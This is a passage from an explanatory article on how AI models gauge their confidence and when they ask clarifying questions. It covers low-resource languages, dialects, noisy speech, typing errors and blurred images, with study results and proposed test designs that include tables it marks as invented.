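| Aya, English | 57.4 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Aya, high-resource | 51.7 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Aya, low-resource | 38.0 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The high-resource group has nine languages, including English. The low-resource group has Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba.

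Llama 3 and Aya were both less accurate in the low-resource languages and worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya was overconfident in every language. Lowering the confidence for all low-resource languages would therefore improve Aya's calibration but worsen Llama 3's.

A low calibration error can also mislead. Llama 3's second-lowest error, 0.08, was in Yoruba, where it got 27 per cent of four-option questions right, little better than guessing. Its confidence was, on average, about as low as its accuracy. But with an AUROC of 0.58, its confidence barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

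Newer and larger models still lose more accuracy than confidence outside English. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which give a probability to each of a fixed set of options. Developers use them to sort requests or block harmful ones. On matched questions, accuracy averaged 3.5 percentage points lower in 13 other languages than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9.

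These differences matter when a program acts on a model's confidence. Suppose a developer finds the cut-off above which 95 per cent of a model's English answers are right. With the same cut-off in Tamil, only 90 per cent of the accepted answers were right, so the share of errors doubled. A few hundred labelled questions are enough for the developer to set a separate cut-off for Tamil. But to reach 95 per cent in Tamil, the models could accept only 60 per cent of their answers, compared with 86 per cent in English. If an assistant asked a clarifying question whenever it rejected an answer, Tamil speakers would face nearly three times as many questions as English speakers.

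A single confidence cut-off can also affect languages unevenly. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that passed the questions they were least confident about to larger models, in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The share of questions passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Passing on the same share in every language removed the difference and barely changed overall accuracy. Low confidence was a fair guide to which errors the larger model could fix for identifying a text's topic (AUROC 0.71), a weaker one for reading comprehension (0.61), and about no better than chance for knowledge questions (0.51).

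Part of the problem may come from training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuning models on widely used languages also made them more confident in languages with little training data, with little or no gain in accuracy.

The language used to ask a model for its confidence also affects its calibration. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten open models judge their own answers. They kept each answer the same and translated only the instruction to judge it, which shifted the calibration error by up to 0.04.

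Developers who can read a model's activations may get a better signal there. Zhou and colleagues found that, for most languages other than English, the layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence than the last layer. Combining suitable layers for each language cut Llama 3's average calibration error on MMMLU from 0.22 to 0.06, but this needs labelled examples in every language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tried to avoid that requirement by training a probe only on French. On one set of questions, its AUROC with Qwen3 8B was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. They didn't test any low-resource languages, where labelled examples are hardest to find.

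### Spotting a misread request

All these figures describe a model's confidence in its answer. Kang and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence in its reading of the question. They counted a maths problem as misread if Qwen3-4B got it wrong unaided but right when given a correct English translation, then compared several ways of detecting misread problems.

Asking the model whether it had understood worked badly, with a balanced accuracy of 61.6 per cent. Random guesses based only on how often the model misread each language scored 66.2 per cent. The model's average confidence in the words of its reasoning scored 77.8 per cent, and a probe trained on its activations scored 85.5 per cent. With the larger gpt-oss-20b, asking the model scored 50.7 per cent, which is about chance, and the probe scored 75.4 per cent.

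The researchers used the probe to decide when to have GPT-4.1 translate a problem into English. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3 to 81.3 per cent. With this method, 86 per cent of the Swahili problems were translated, but only 19 per cent of the problems across all ten languages. An assistant could therefore have another model translate a request before asking the user to clarify it, if that model is better at the language.

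### Declining in several languages

A model might also check an answer by commenting on it in more than one language. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model first judges its own answer three times. It then writes comments on the answer in the user's language and in related ones, and judges the answer again after each comment. For each language, the method compares how far the comments shifted the model's judgements with how far its first judgements were from a coin toss. If the comments had the larger effect in any language, the model decides whether to decline by a majority vote over all the later judgements; otherwise, it relies on the first judgements.

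On a translated exam in eight languages, GPT-4o made the right choice between answering and declining 73.8 per cent of the time with this method, and 71.3 per cent with comments only in the question's own language. It did best in Italian, at 83.0 per cent, and worst in Telugu, at 66.0 per cent. A model that always answers gets a score equal to its accuracy, so part of the gap between the two languages may come from GPT-4o being more accurate in Italian.

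Telling a model to be more careful can affect its answers differently in different languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned them, multilingual models such as Gemma-4-31B flagged the unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they rejected more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English.

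### What exam scores leave out

The best current models do nearly as well on exams in their weaker languages as in English. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages, is 98.5 per cent of its English score. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the figure is 87.0 per cent. The highest Yoruba figure Anthropic listed in October 2025 was 78.9 per cent, on a different version of the exam.

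A model can get an exam question wrong because it misunderstood the question, didn't know the facts or reasoned badly, and its score doesn't show which. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted the errors of a large Qwen3 model by hand. More than 96 per cent of its errors on a Bengali test of regional knowledge came from not knowing the facts. The much smaller Qwen3-4B failed Swahili maths problems mainly because it misread them.

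Skorobogat and colleagues prefer to have a model translate English texts into another language and back, then check whether the meaning is preserved. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 with widely spoken languages and below 50 with low-resource ones. The test measures writing as well as reading, so a low score doesn't prove that the model misunderstands its users, but it suggests that a clarifying question the model writes in that language may be garbled.

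Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants, comes closer to testing understanding alone because each question is about a short passage that contains the facts the model needs. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the decision models got 98.8 per cent right in English and 83.5 per cent in Tamil. They got 92.6 per cent right when the same items were translated into Tamil by a language model rather than a person. A test that relied on machine translation would have hidden more than half of the gap between English and Tamil.

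Even so, Belebele is only a partial test, because its questions have clear answers among the listed options and the model has no chance to request clarification. MASSIVE, a set of commands to a voice assistant in 51 languages, is closer to what users write. The decision models identified the purpose of 92.2 per cent of the English commands and scored 5.5 points lower on average in the other languages. Yet they named a text's topic almost as well in those languages as in English. A model can apparently recognise that a message is about alarms and still misidentify what the user wants done.

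### Dialects and mixed languages

A model can also misread a dialect of a language it knows well. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a user who asks a shopping agent to buy red pants in medium. An American user would mean trousers, but a British user would mean underwear. The model may be fluent in both kinds of English and have no reason to think the word is unclear. Less common dialects are even harder. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) found that leading models struggled even to define single words in the dialect of Mainz, a German city.

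Many people also mix languages. If someone puts a Swahili time in an English sentence, the assistant may not be able to tell which way of counting the hours they mean. Methods that use a different cut-off or set of layers for each language have no obvious setting for such a message. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script, but people often type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters because it is quicker on their phone.

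There seems to be almost no research on when models ask clarifying questions in languages other than English. Existing tests measure how often models give wrong answers in these languages, but not whether they ask for clarification when they should.

### A test with paired requests

Researchers could fill this gap with pairs of requests, one in the weak language and one in English, whose meaning they know.

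Native speakers would write the requests. Each writer gets a situation, such as wanting to get up at eight the next day, and writes what they would normally type. They aren't given English sentences to translate, because translations can follow the English wording too closely. Two other speakers, who haven't seen the situation, then say what the request means. It counts as clear if both give the intended meaning, and as unclear if they disagree or see more than one possible meaning.

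A bilingual speaker then writes an English counterpart that leaves the reader equally unsure. This can be difficult. For example, the Swahili pronoun "yeye" can mean "he" or "she", so a request that could refer to either of two people in Swahili may become clear in English.

The tasks should need hardly any knowledge, such as setting an alarm or sending a message to a contact. The model restates the request, gives the probability that its restatement is what the user meant, and then answers, asks or declines. It should restate the request in a language it knows well, because it can copy the Swahili phrase "saa mbili asubuhi" (8 a.m., but literally "hour two in the morning") perfectly and still set the alarm for two. Restating may also make the model more careful, so researchers should also run the requests without this step and compare how often the model asks for clarification.

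Bilingual people should mark the restatements, or at least check a large sample of the marks. Yeom and colleagues first used an automated judge and found a gap of 4 percentage points between accuracy on English and Hindi exam questions. When they matched the chosen options exactly, the gap was 20 points.

Researchers can then calculate the calibration error and AUROC for each language and count two kinds of mistake. The first is acting on an unclear or misread request without asking or saying what the model assumed. The second is asking about a clear request that the model had understood. If the model misread a clear request, it is right to ask, even if a native speaker finds the question odd.

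### An invented set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how one model might do on 100 clear and 100 unclear requests in each language.

| Result | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requests restated correctly | 96 | 70 |
| Average confidence in the reading | 95% | 87% |
| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Clear, understood, asked anyway | 4 | 7 |
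| Clear, understood, got the task wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Clear, misread, asked | 2 | 6 |
| Clear, misread, went ahead | 2 | 24 |
| Unclear, went ahead | 40 | 65 |

An ordinary test would show only that the model got 6 of the clear tasks wrong in English and 27 in Swahili. The restatements show that it had misread the request in 24 of the 27 Swahili failures. Among the requests it read correctly, it got about as many wrong in Swahili as in English, so it needs better Swahili rather than more practice with alarms.

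The model could hardly tell the Swahili requests it had misread from those it had understood. It asked about only 20 per cent of the misread requests and 10 per cent of the others. It also asked about 13 clear requests in Swahili and 6 in English, but the extra questions are weak evidence that it was more careful in Swahili.

Suppose the model was 95 per cent confident about 60 of the clear Swahili requests and understood 45 of them. It was 75 per cent confident about the other 40 and understood 25. A developer could correct the calibration by replacing 95 per cent with 75 and 75 per cent with 63. If a mistake wastes ten minutes and a question takes one, as before, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 89 per cent sure. Before the correction, it would ask about only the 40 lower-confidence requests. Afterwards it would ask about all 100, including the 70 it had understood. The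 correction prevents many wrong guesses but adds many needless questions. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling which requests it misread, or misread fewer of them.

A real test would need more requests. The English AUROC depends on only four misread requests, so one or two different results could change it a great deal.

### How to ask in a weak language

An assistant should normally ask clarifying questions in the language the user chose. Switching to English shuts out users who don't speak it, and those who speak only a little may agree to something they haven't understood. But if the user has already written comfortably in a language the model knows better, the assistant can ask in both languages and let the user pick.

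Asking the user to repeat the request rarely helps, because the same difficult words will probably come back. If the model restates what it understood, the user has something to check, as with "She had a boy?" in conversation. A restatement works best when the model and the user can't interpret it differently. For the Swahili speaker, "Alarm at 08:00?" is a better question than "Alarm at saa mbili asubuhi?", because the user will say yes to the second whichever time the model has in mind.

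Offering choices also makes the user's reply easier for the model to understand. If the assistant offers 08:00, 02:00 and "another time" as numbered options, the user can answer with a single digit. A digit is more likely to settle the matter than a sentence the model may misread, so asking is more often worthwhile. The list needs an option such as "another time" because the model's guesses may all be wrong.

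If the assistant can't produce two plausible readings, it can quote the words it is unsure about and ask what they mean. In an English example from *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), someone directing a block-building task said "now the same thing on the other side", and a model asked what that phrase meant. This should also work in a language the model knows poorly, because it can copy a phrase without understanding it. However, the user's explanation may be as hard for the model to understand as the phrase.

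If the user's reply to a clarifying question doesn't help, a second question in the same language probably won't either. The assistant can have another model translate the request, or do the part it understood and tell the user which part it left undone.

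## Testing with noisy speech, typing errors and unclear images

Asking users to repeat themselves works better when the problem is noise than when the model knows their language poorly, where repetition rarely helps. If a lorry passes while a user is asking for an alarm at seven, they can repeat the time once the lorry has gone.

A noisy request differs from an ambiguous one because the user's words had only one meaning. If noise covers the word "seven", the assistant only has to recover that word, and the user has nothing to decide or explain. A question about "the Giants" is ambiguous even in a perfect recording, because the name could mean any of three teams.

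### One word or ten

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Suppose someone says, "Okay so um I was thinking that you know it would probably be best to just not email Maria today." If the speech recogniser misses the first ten of these twenty words, the word error rate is 50 per cent, but the assistant can still understand that it shouldn't email Maria. If the recogniser misses only "not", the error rate is 5 per cent, but the assistant emails her.

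OpenAI wants an assistant to check with the user when a "not" seems to be missing, but the assistant can do this only if it notices. OpenAI mentions contradictory information as another sign of a mistake, and "Send Maria the contract, I haven't checked it yet" is odd enough to query. If the request is only "Send Maria the contract", nothing suggests that the user left out "don't".

### Accept, confirm or reject

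Older spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, used the speech recogniser's confidence score to decide how to respond, typically with two thresholds. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, a system would accept "Boston" at a confidence of 0.9, ask "Did you say Boston?" at 0.6, and ask the caller to repeat the request at 0.2. It could also confirm less directly by asking "What day do you want to fly to Boston?", which states the assumption and moves the conversation on. Horvitz's LookOut used similar thresholds to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing.

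These systems handled a single task and, as *Ask, Don't Guess* points out, often made people repeat a whole turn when only part of it was in doubt. The recogniser's confidence also does not measure the harm a mistake would cause, so designers had to set stricter thresholds for payments than for questions about opening hours.

### Asking only about the doubtful words

*Ask, Don't Guess* (October 2026) describes PARDON, a system that looks for the words that a repetition would correct. The researchers trained it on recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with both a distant microphone and one worn by each speaker. They ran the same speech recogniser on both versions, and where the transcripts differed, a clearer signal would probably have helped. PARDON learns not to ask for a repetition when both transcripts contain the same error, such as "their" for "there", because hearing the word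 again would not correct it.

As the person speaks, PARDON estimates how many errors a repetition would correct at each word:

expected corrections = e × [(1 − d) + d × n]

Here e is the probability that a repetition would correct an error at that word or in the gap before it, d is the probability that the error consists of missing words, and n is the likely number of missing words. If e is 0.6, d is 0.5 and n is 3, the result is 1.2. One sign of missing words is a stretch where a voice detector finds speech but the recogniser produces no text.

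PARDON then compares these corrections with the speaker's effort. Suppose an interruption counts as 1 unit of effort and each repeated word as 0.5. Three neighbouring words with expected corrections of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 add up to 2.9. Subtracting 1.5 for repeating them leaves 1.4, which is more than the 1 for interrupting, so PARDON asks the speaker to repeat the words. Before asking, it waits for some clearer speech, to avoid interrupting while the noise continues.

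In one meeting, the recogniser wrote "We have the number buttons, I guess." PARDON's question was "What did you say before 'the number'?" and the reply, "Leave out", reversed the sentence's meaning. The same recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fits it into the transcript. The model can change only the doubtful words, so a bad reply can't affect the rest of the transcript.

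The table shows word error rates in per cent. The figures after clarification are calculated from the reported reductions. The replies were either a synthetic voice reading the correct words or the recording from the speaker's own microphone.

| Recordings | Before | After, synthetic replies | After, recorded replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings (AMI) | 30.0 | about 23 | about 25 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 64.1 | about 53 | about 56 |

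Filtering out the noise raised both error rates. A language model that chose among five candidate transcripts, without asking anyone, removed only 5 or 6 per cent of the errors, so hearing the words again helped much more than guessing them from context. But the gains in meetings required about five interruptions per minute of speech. At that rate, an assistant would interrupt about four in ten spoken requests if each lasted five seconds.

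PARDON also missed many of the errors that a clearer signal would correct. When it was set so that 70 per cent of the words it flagged were such errors, it found only about a third of these errors in the meetings and half in the dinner parties.

PARDON's questions sometimes failed. One speaker's reply was "For I yeah the whistle", which the recogniser transcribed as "For hell yeah, the whistle". The language model kept only "The whistle", so the sentence was no better than before. Another time, the recogniser transcribed the reply correctly, but the language model dropped "subtitles" and "buttons" from it. PARDON also asked about words that were already right, and twice the correction introduced a mistake. The researchers give examples of these failures but not rates. Real speakers may also paraphrase instead of repeating themselves.

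An assistant that carries out requests would also need to consider which words matter. With the numbers in the example above, PARDON would never ask about a single missing "not", but it could easily ask about five lost words of small talk. One missing word can add at most one correction, and subtracting 0.5 for repeating it leaves too little to justify an interruption. A better rule would multiply each word's expected corrections by the harm that losing the word could do, though this would require a way to judge that harm.

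### Names and codes on the telephone

*EVA-Bench*, from May 2026, tests 12 voice agents on 213 simulated calls about flights, staff services and computer support. The agents have to clear up doubts before changing a record, but not before looking one up. This is sensible because a misheard booking code will usually bring up no booking or a stranger's, and the agent can then ask again before it cancels the wrong flight.

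An agent can reach the right result and still fail the accuracy test, for instance by skipping a required confirmation or misstating a fee. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74 per cent of tasks but passed the whole accuracy test on only 47 per cent of calls.

Seven of the agents first turned speech into text and then passed the text to a language model. Those that correctly transcribed fewer than 70 per cent of names, codes and similar details completed 37 per cent of tasks, compared with 60 per cent for the others. The language models also varied, which may explain part of this difference. A caller's French accent lowered the seven agents' completion rate by 10 percentage points on average. Coffee-shop noise lowered it by about the same amount, and the two together lowered it by 19 points.

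The three agents that processed speech directly lost no more than 5 points on average, even with both. One possible reason is that a transcript doesn't show how certain the recogniser was of each word. The word "fifty" looks the same in a transcript whether the recogniser was confident or rated "fifteen" almost as likely. Developers could give the language model the recogniser's confidence in each word or its second choice, so that the model can check uncertain words with the user.

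Confirmation can also fail. Many agents that worked from text did not respond to short utterances or spelled-out words, which are how people answer questions like "Was that a B or a D?" Agents also misspoke codes, and a caller hearing a new confirmation code can't tell that one letter is wrong.

### Stuttering and changes of mind

Some speech is hard for models to understand but clear to people. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic voices to add repetitions, pauses, corrections and background noise to 2,300 general-knowledge questions. When the speech contained repeated sounds or words, 22 speech models kept an average of 76 per cent of their accuracy on fluent speech. The figure was 95 per cent for repeated whole words, but 65 per cent for repeated sounds inside words, as in some kinds of stuttering. Human listeners judged the meaning clear almost every time.

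Liu and colleagues also made mild, medium and severe versions of each problem. The table shows the percentage of its normal accuracy that GPT-4o kept when it read transcripts from two speech recognisers, Whisper and Wav2Vec.

| Problem | Whisper: mild | medium | severe | Wav2Vec: mild | medium | severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 100 | 94 | 70 | 89 | 57 | 9 |
| Background music | 99 | 98 | 97 | 91 | 84 | 69 |
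| Pauses | 99 | 94 | 88 | 89 | 78 | 66 |
| Repeated words | 99 | 99 | 98 | 101 | 99 | 100 |
| Repeated sounds | 87 | 69 | 58 | 89 | 77 | 68 |

GPT-4o did far better with Whisper than with Wav2Vec when the speech had severe white noise, but it did better with Wav2Vec when sounds were repeated. A developer who tests an assistant only with background noise could therefore choose the worse speech recogniser for people who stutter.

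The scores count only right answers and give no credit for asking for clarification. GPT-4o-audio, which processes sound directly, kept 94 per cent of its accuracy with repetitions but only 20 per cent with white noise. The scores don't show whether it gave wrong answers or said that it couldn't hear.

Asking someone who stutters to repeat a request is a poor solution, because the second attempt may contain as many repetitions and take as much effort. The assistant would do better to offer its best guess, so the user can answer "yes", or to let them type the word.

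Repeating a request also creates two versions of it, and the model has to use the right one. When speakers corrected themselves, for instance by asking for the capital of Italy and then saying they meant France, the models kept 74 per cent of their accuracy on average. When speakers talked about something else, said "Let's start over" and then asked their question, some models kept more than 85 per cent of their accuracy, while the others kept less than 30 per cent, often because they didn't discard the false start. An assistant with that weakness might ask the user to repeat a request and then act on the first version.

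### Someone else in the room

An assistant can hear every word correctly and still be wrong about who said it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, describe a user who asks, "Should we order the new pasta?" while a companion says, "No, let's just get the usual." A model that assumes there is only one speaker will interpret the companion's reply as the user changing their mind.

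One study tested five speech models on about 2,000 synthetic interruptions by a second person, keeping only recordings that a speech recogniser could transcribe without error. Low confidence in the words would therefore have given little warning that a model might respond wrongly. The models were supposed to use the second person's remark if it helped with what the user wanted, and otherwise ignore it. They did this only 19 to 24 per cent of the time. However, people can reasonably disagree about how to respond to an interruption. ChatGPT-4o-audio still averaged about 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, so some replies that broke the rule were evidently useful.

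The model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score rose from 24 to only 37 per cent when it was told that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker. Training it on interruptions raised the score to 82 per cent, but the model had mostly learned to recognise the wording of interruptions. In 86 per cent of cases where a single voice spoke both parts, it still responded as if someone had interrupted. Lee and colleagues then added ordinary conversations and single-voice copies of interruptions to the training. This cut the false alarms to 16 per cent and left the score on interruptions by a second speaker at 83 per cent. On 100 recordings of real people, the score rose from 17 per cent before any training to 60 per cent.

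The single-voice copies worked because the model could identify the right response only from the sound. Training on noisy requests could use the same idea. If every noisy recording in the training data needs a clarifying question, a model can learn to ask one whenever a recording is noisy. The training data also needs equally noisy recordings with every important word intact.

### Typing errors

Most typing errors are harmless. "Whats teh wether in Leeds tomorow" contains four mistakes, but an assistant can answer it without asking a question or commenting on the spelling. The dangerous mistakes produce another valid message, as when someone types £1,500 instead of £150. A spelling checker can't detect this, and text has no equivalent of the faint sounds in a recording that could help recover the intended message.

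The assistant can still compare the message with what it knows. If the user has paid the same cleaner £150 every month and now asks to pay her £1,500, the assistant should check first. It should quote the amount, because a user who hasn't noticed the extra zero will answer "yes" to "Are you sure?" but may notice it if the assistant says, "£1,500? You usually pay £150."

### Unclear images

OpenAI gives two examples of images that an assistant can't read properly. In the first, a user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should say that it can't quite make out the label and ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI rejects "I can't answer that", which gives the user nothing to do next, and a reply that identifies the pill as ibuprofen. That guess is dangerous because ibuprofen is a common drug, so the user has no reason to doubt it.

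In the second example, a user holds a printed page up to the camera and glare hides the text. The assistant should mention the glare and ask the user to adjust the page or read it aloud. OpenAI rejects the reply "I can't see what you're showing me", which is less accurate and doesn't tell the user what to change. In both examples the user can probably read the words easily, so answering a question takes them little effort and is likely to solve the problem.

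Sometimes the rest of an image supplies the missing part. Suppose a receipt lists two items, one at £4.50 and one that could be £3.20 or £8.20. If the total is clearly £7.70, the second item must be £3.20, and the assistant doesn't have to ask. If a thumb covers the total, the assistant should report the first price and ask about the second. A test of image reading should include both kinds of receipt, so that it catches an assistant that asks about every blurred digit even when the total shows what the digit is.

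### A graded test

Researchers could test all this by giving an assistant the same request at several levels of damage and varying which words the damage affects.

Researchers would start with short requests such as "Could you please set an alarm for seven tomorrow morning, thanks." Several people would mark the words whose loss would change what the assistant should do. Here "seven" is critical, while "please" and "thanks" are not. The researchers would then place the same burst of noise over either a critical word or an unimportant one of similar length, at mild, medium and severe levels. For typed requests, they would change the same number of letters in either kind of word, and for images they would blur either a critical area or an unimportant one of the same size.

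The tests should include requests with a word missing and requests with a word changed into another, since "fifteen" heard as "fifty" leaves no gap to signal the error. In some requests, the lost information should also appear elsewhere. If noise covers "two" in "Book a table for two, just me and my wife", the assistant should book the table without asking.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how often two assistants might ask a clarifying question, in per cent.

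| Damage | A: unimportant words | A: critical words | B: unimportant words | B: critical words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild | 3 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 48 | 45 | 47 |
| Severe | 6 | 90 | 85 | 88 |

If a test damaged only critical words, the two assistants would score nearly the same. The other columns show that B asks whenever the signal is bad, while A asks when it is missing information it needs. On a noisy street, B would ask for clarification on almost every request. An assistant that never asked would have low figures in all four columns.

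Ask rates alone don't show whether A asked about the right requests. Suppose that at the medium level it misheard the critical word in 50 requests out of 100. If 44 of its 48 questions concerned those requests, it asked needlessly 4 times and went ahead with a misheard word 6 times. Those six mistakes may be tolerable if they only set alarms for the wrong time, but not if they send payments to the wrong account. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with requests where a mistake would do more harm, and check that the assistant starts asking at lower levels of noise.

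Testers should also run each request several times, because a single run is weak evidence of how reliable an assistant is. *EVA-Bench* found that the share of calls an agent handled accurately at least once in five attempts was typically 44 percentage points higher than the agent's estimated chance of getting all five attempts right.

Finally, the simulated user should answer each question twice, once clearly and once through the same noise. Researchers can then compare how often the assistant sets the right alarm after clear and noisy replies. If it does well only after clear replies, it should offer numbered choices or a keypad when the noise continues, rather than ask the user to say "seven" a third time.
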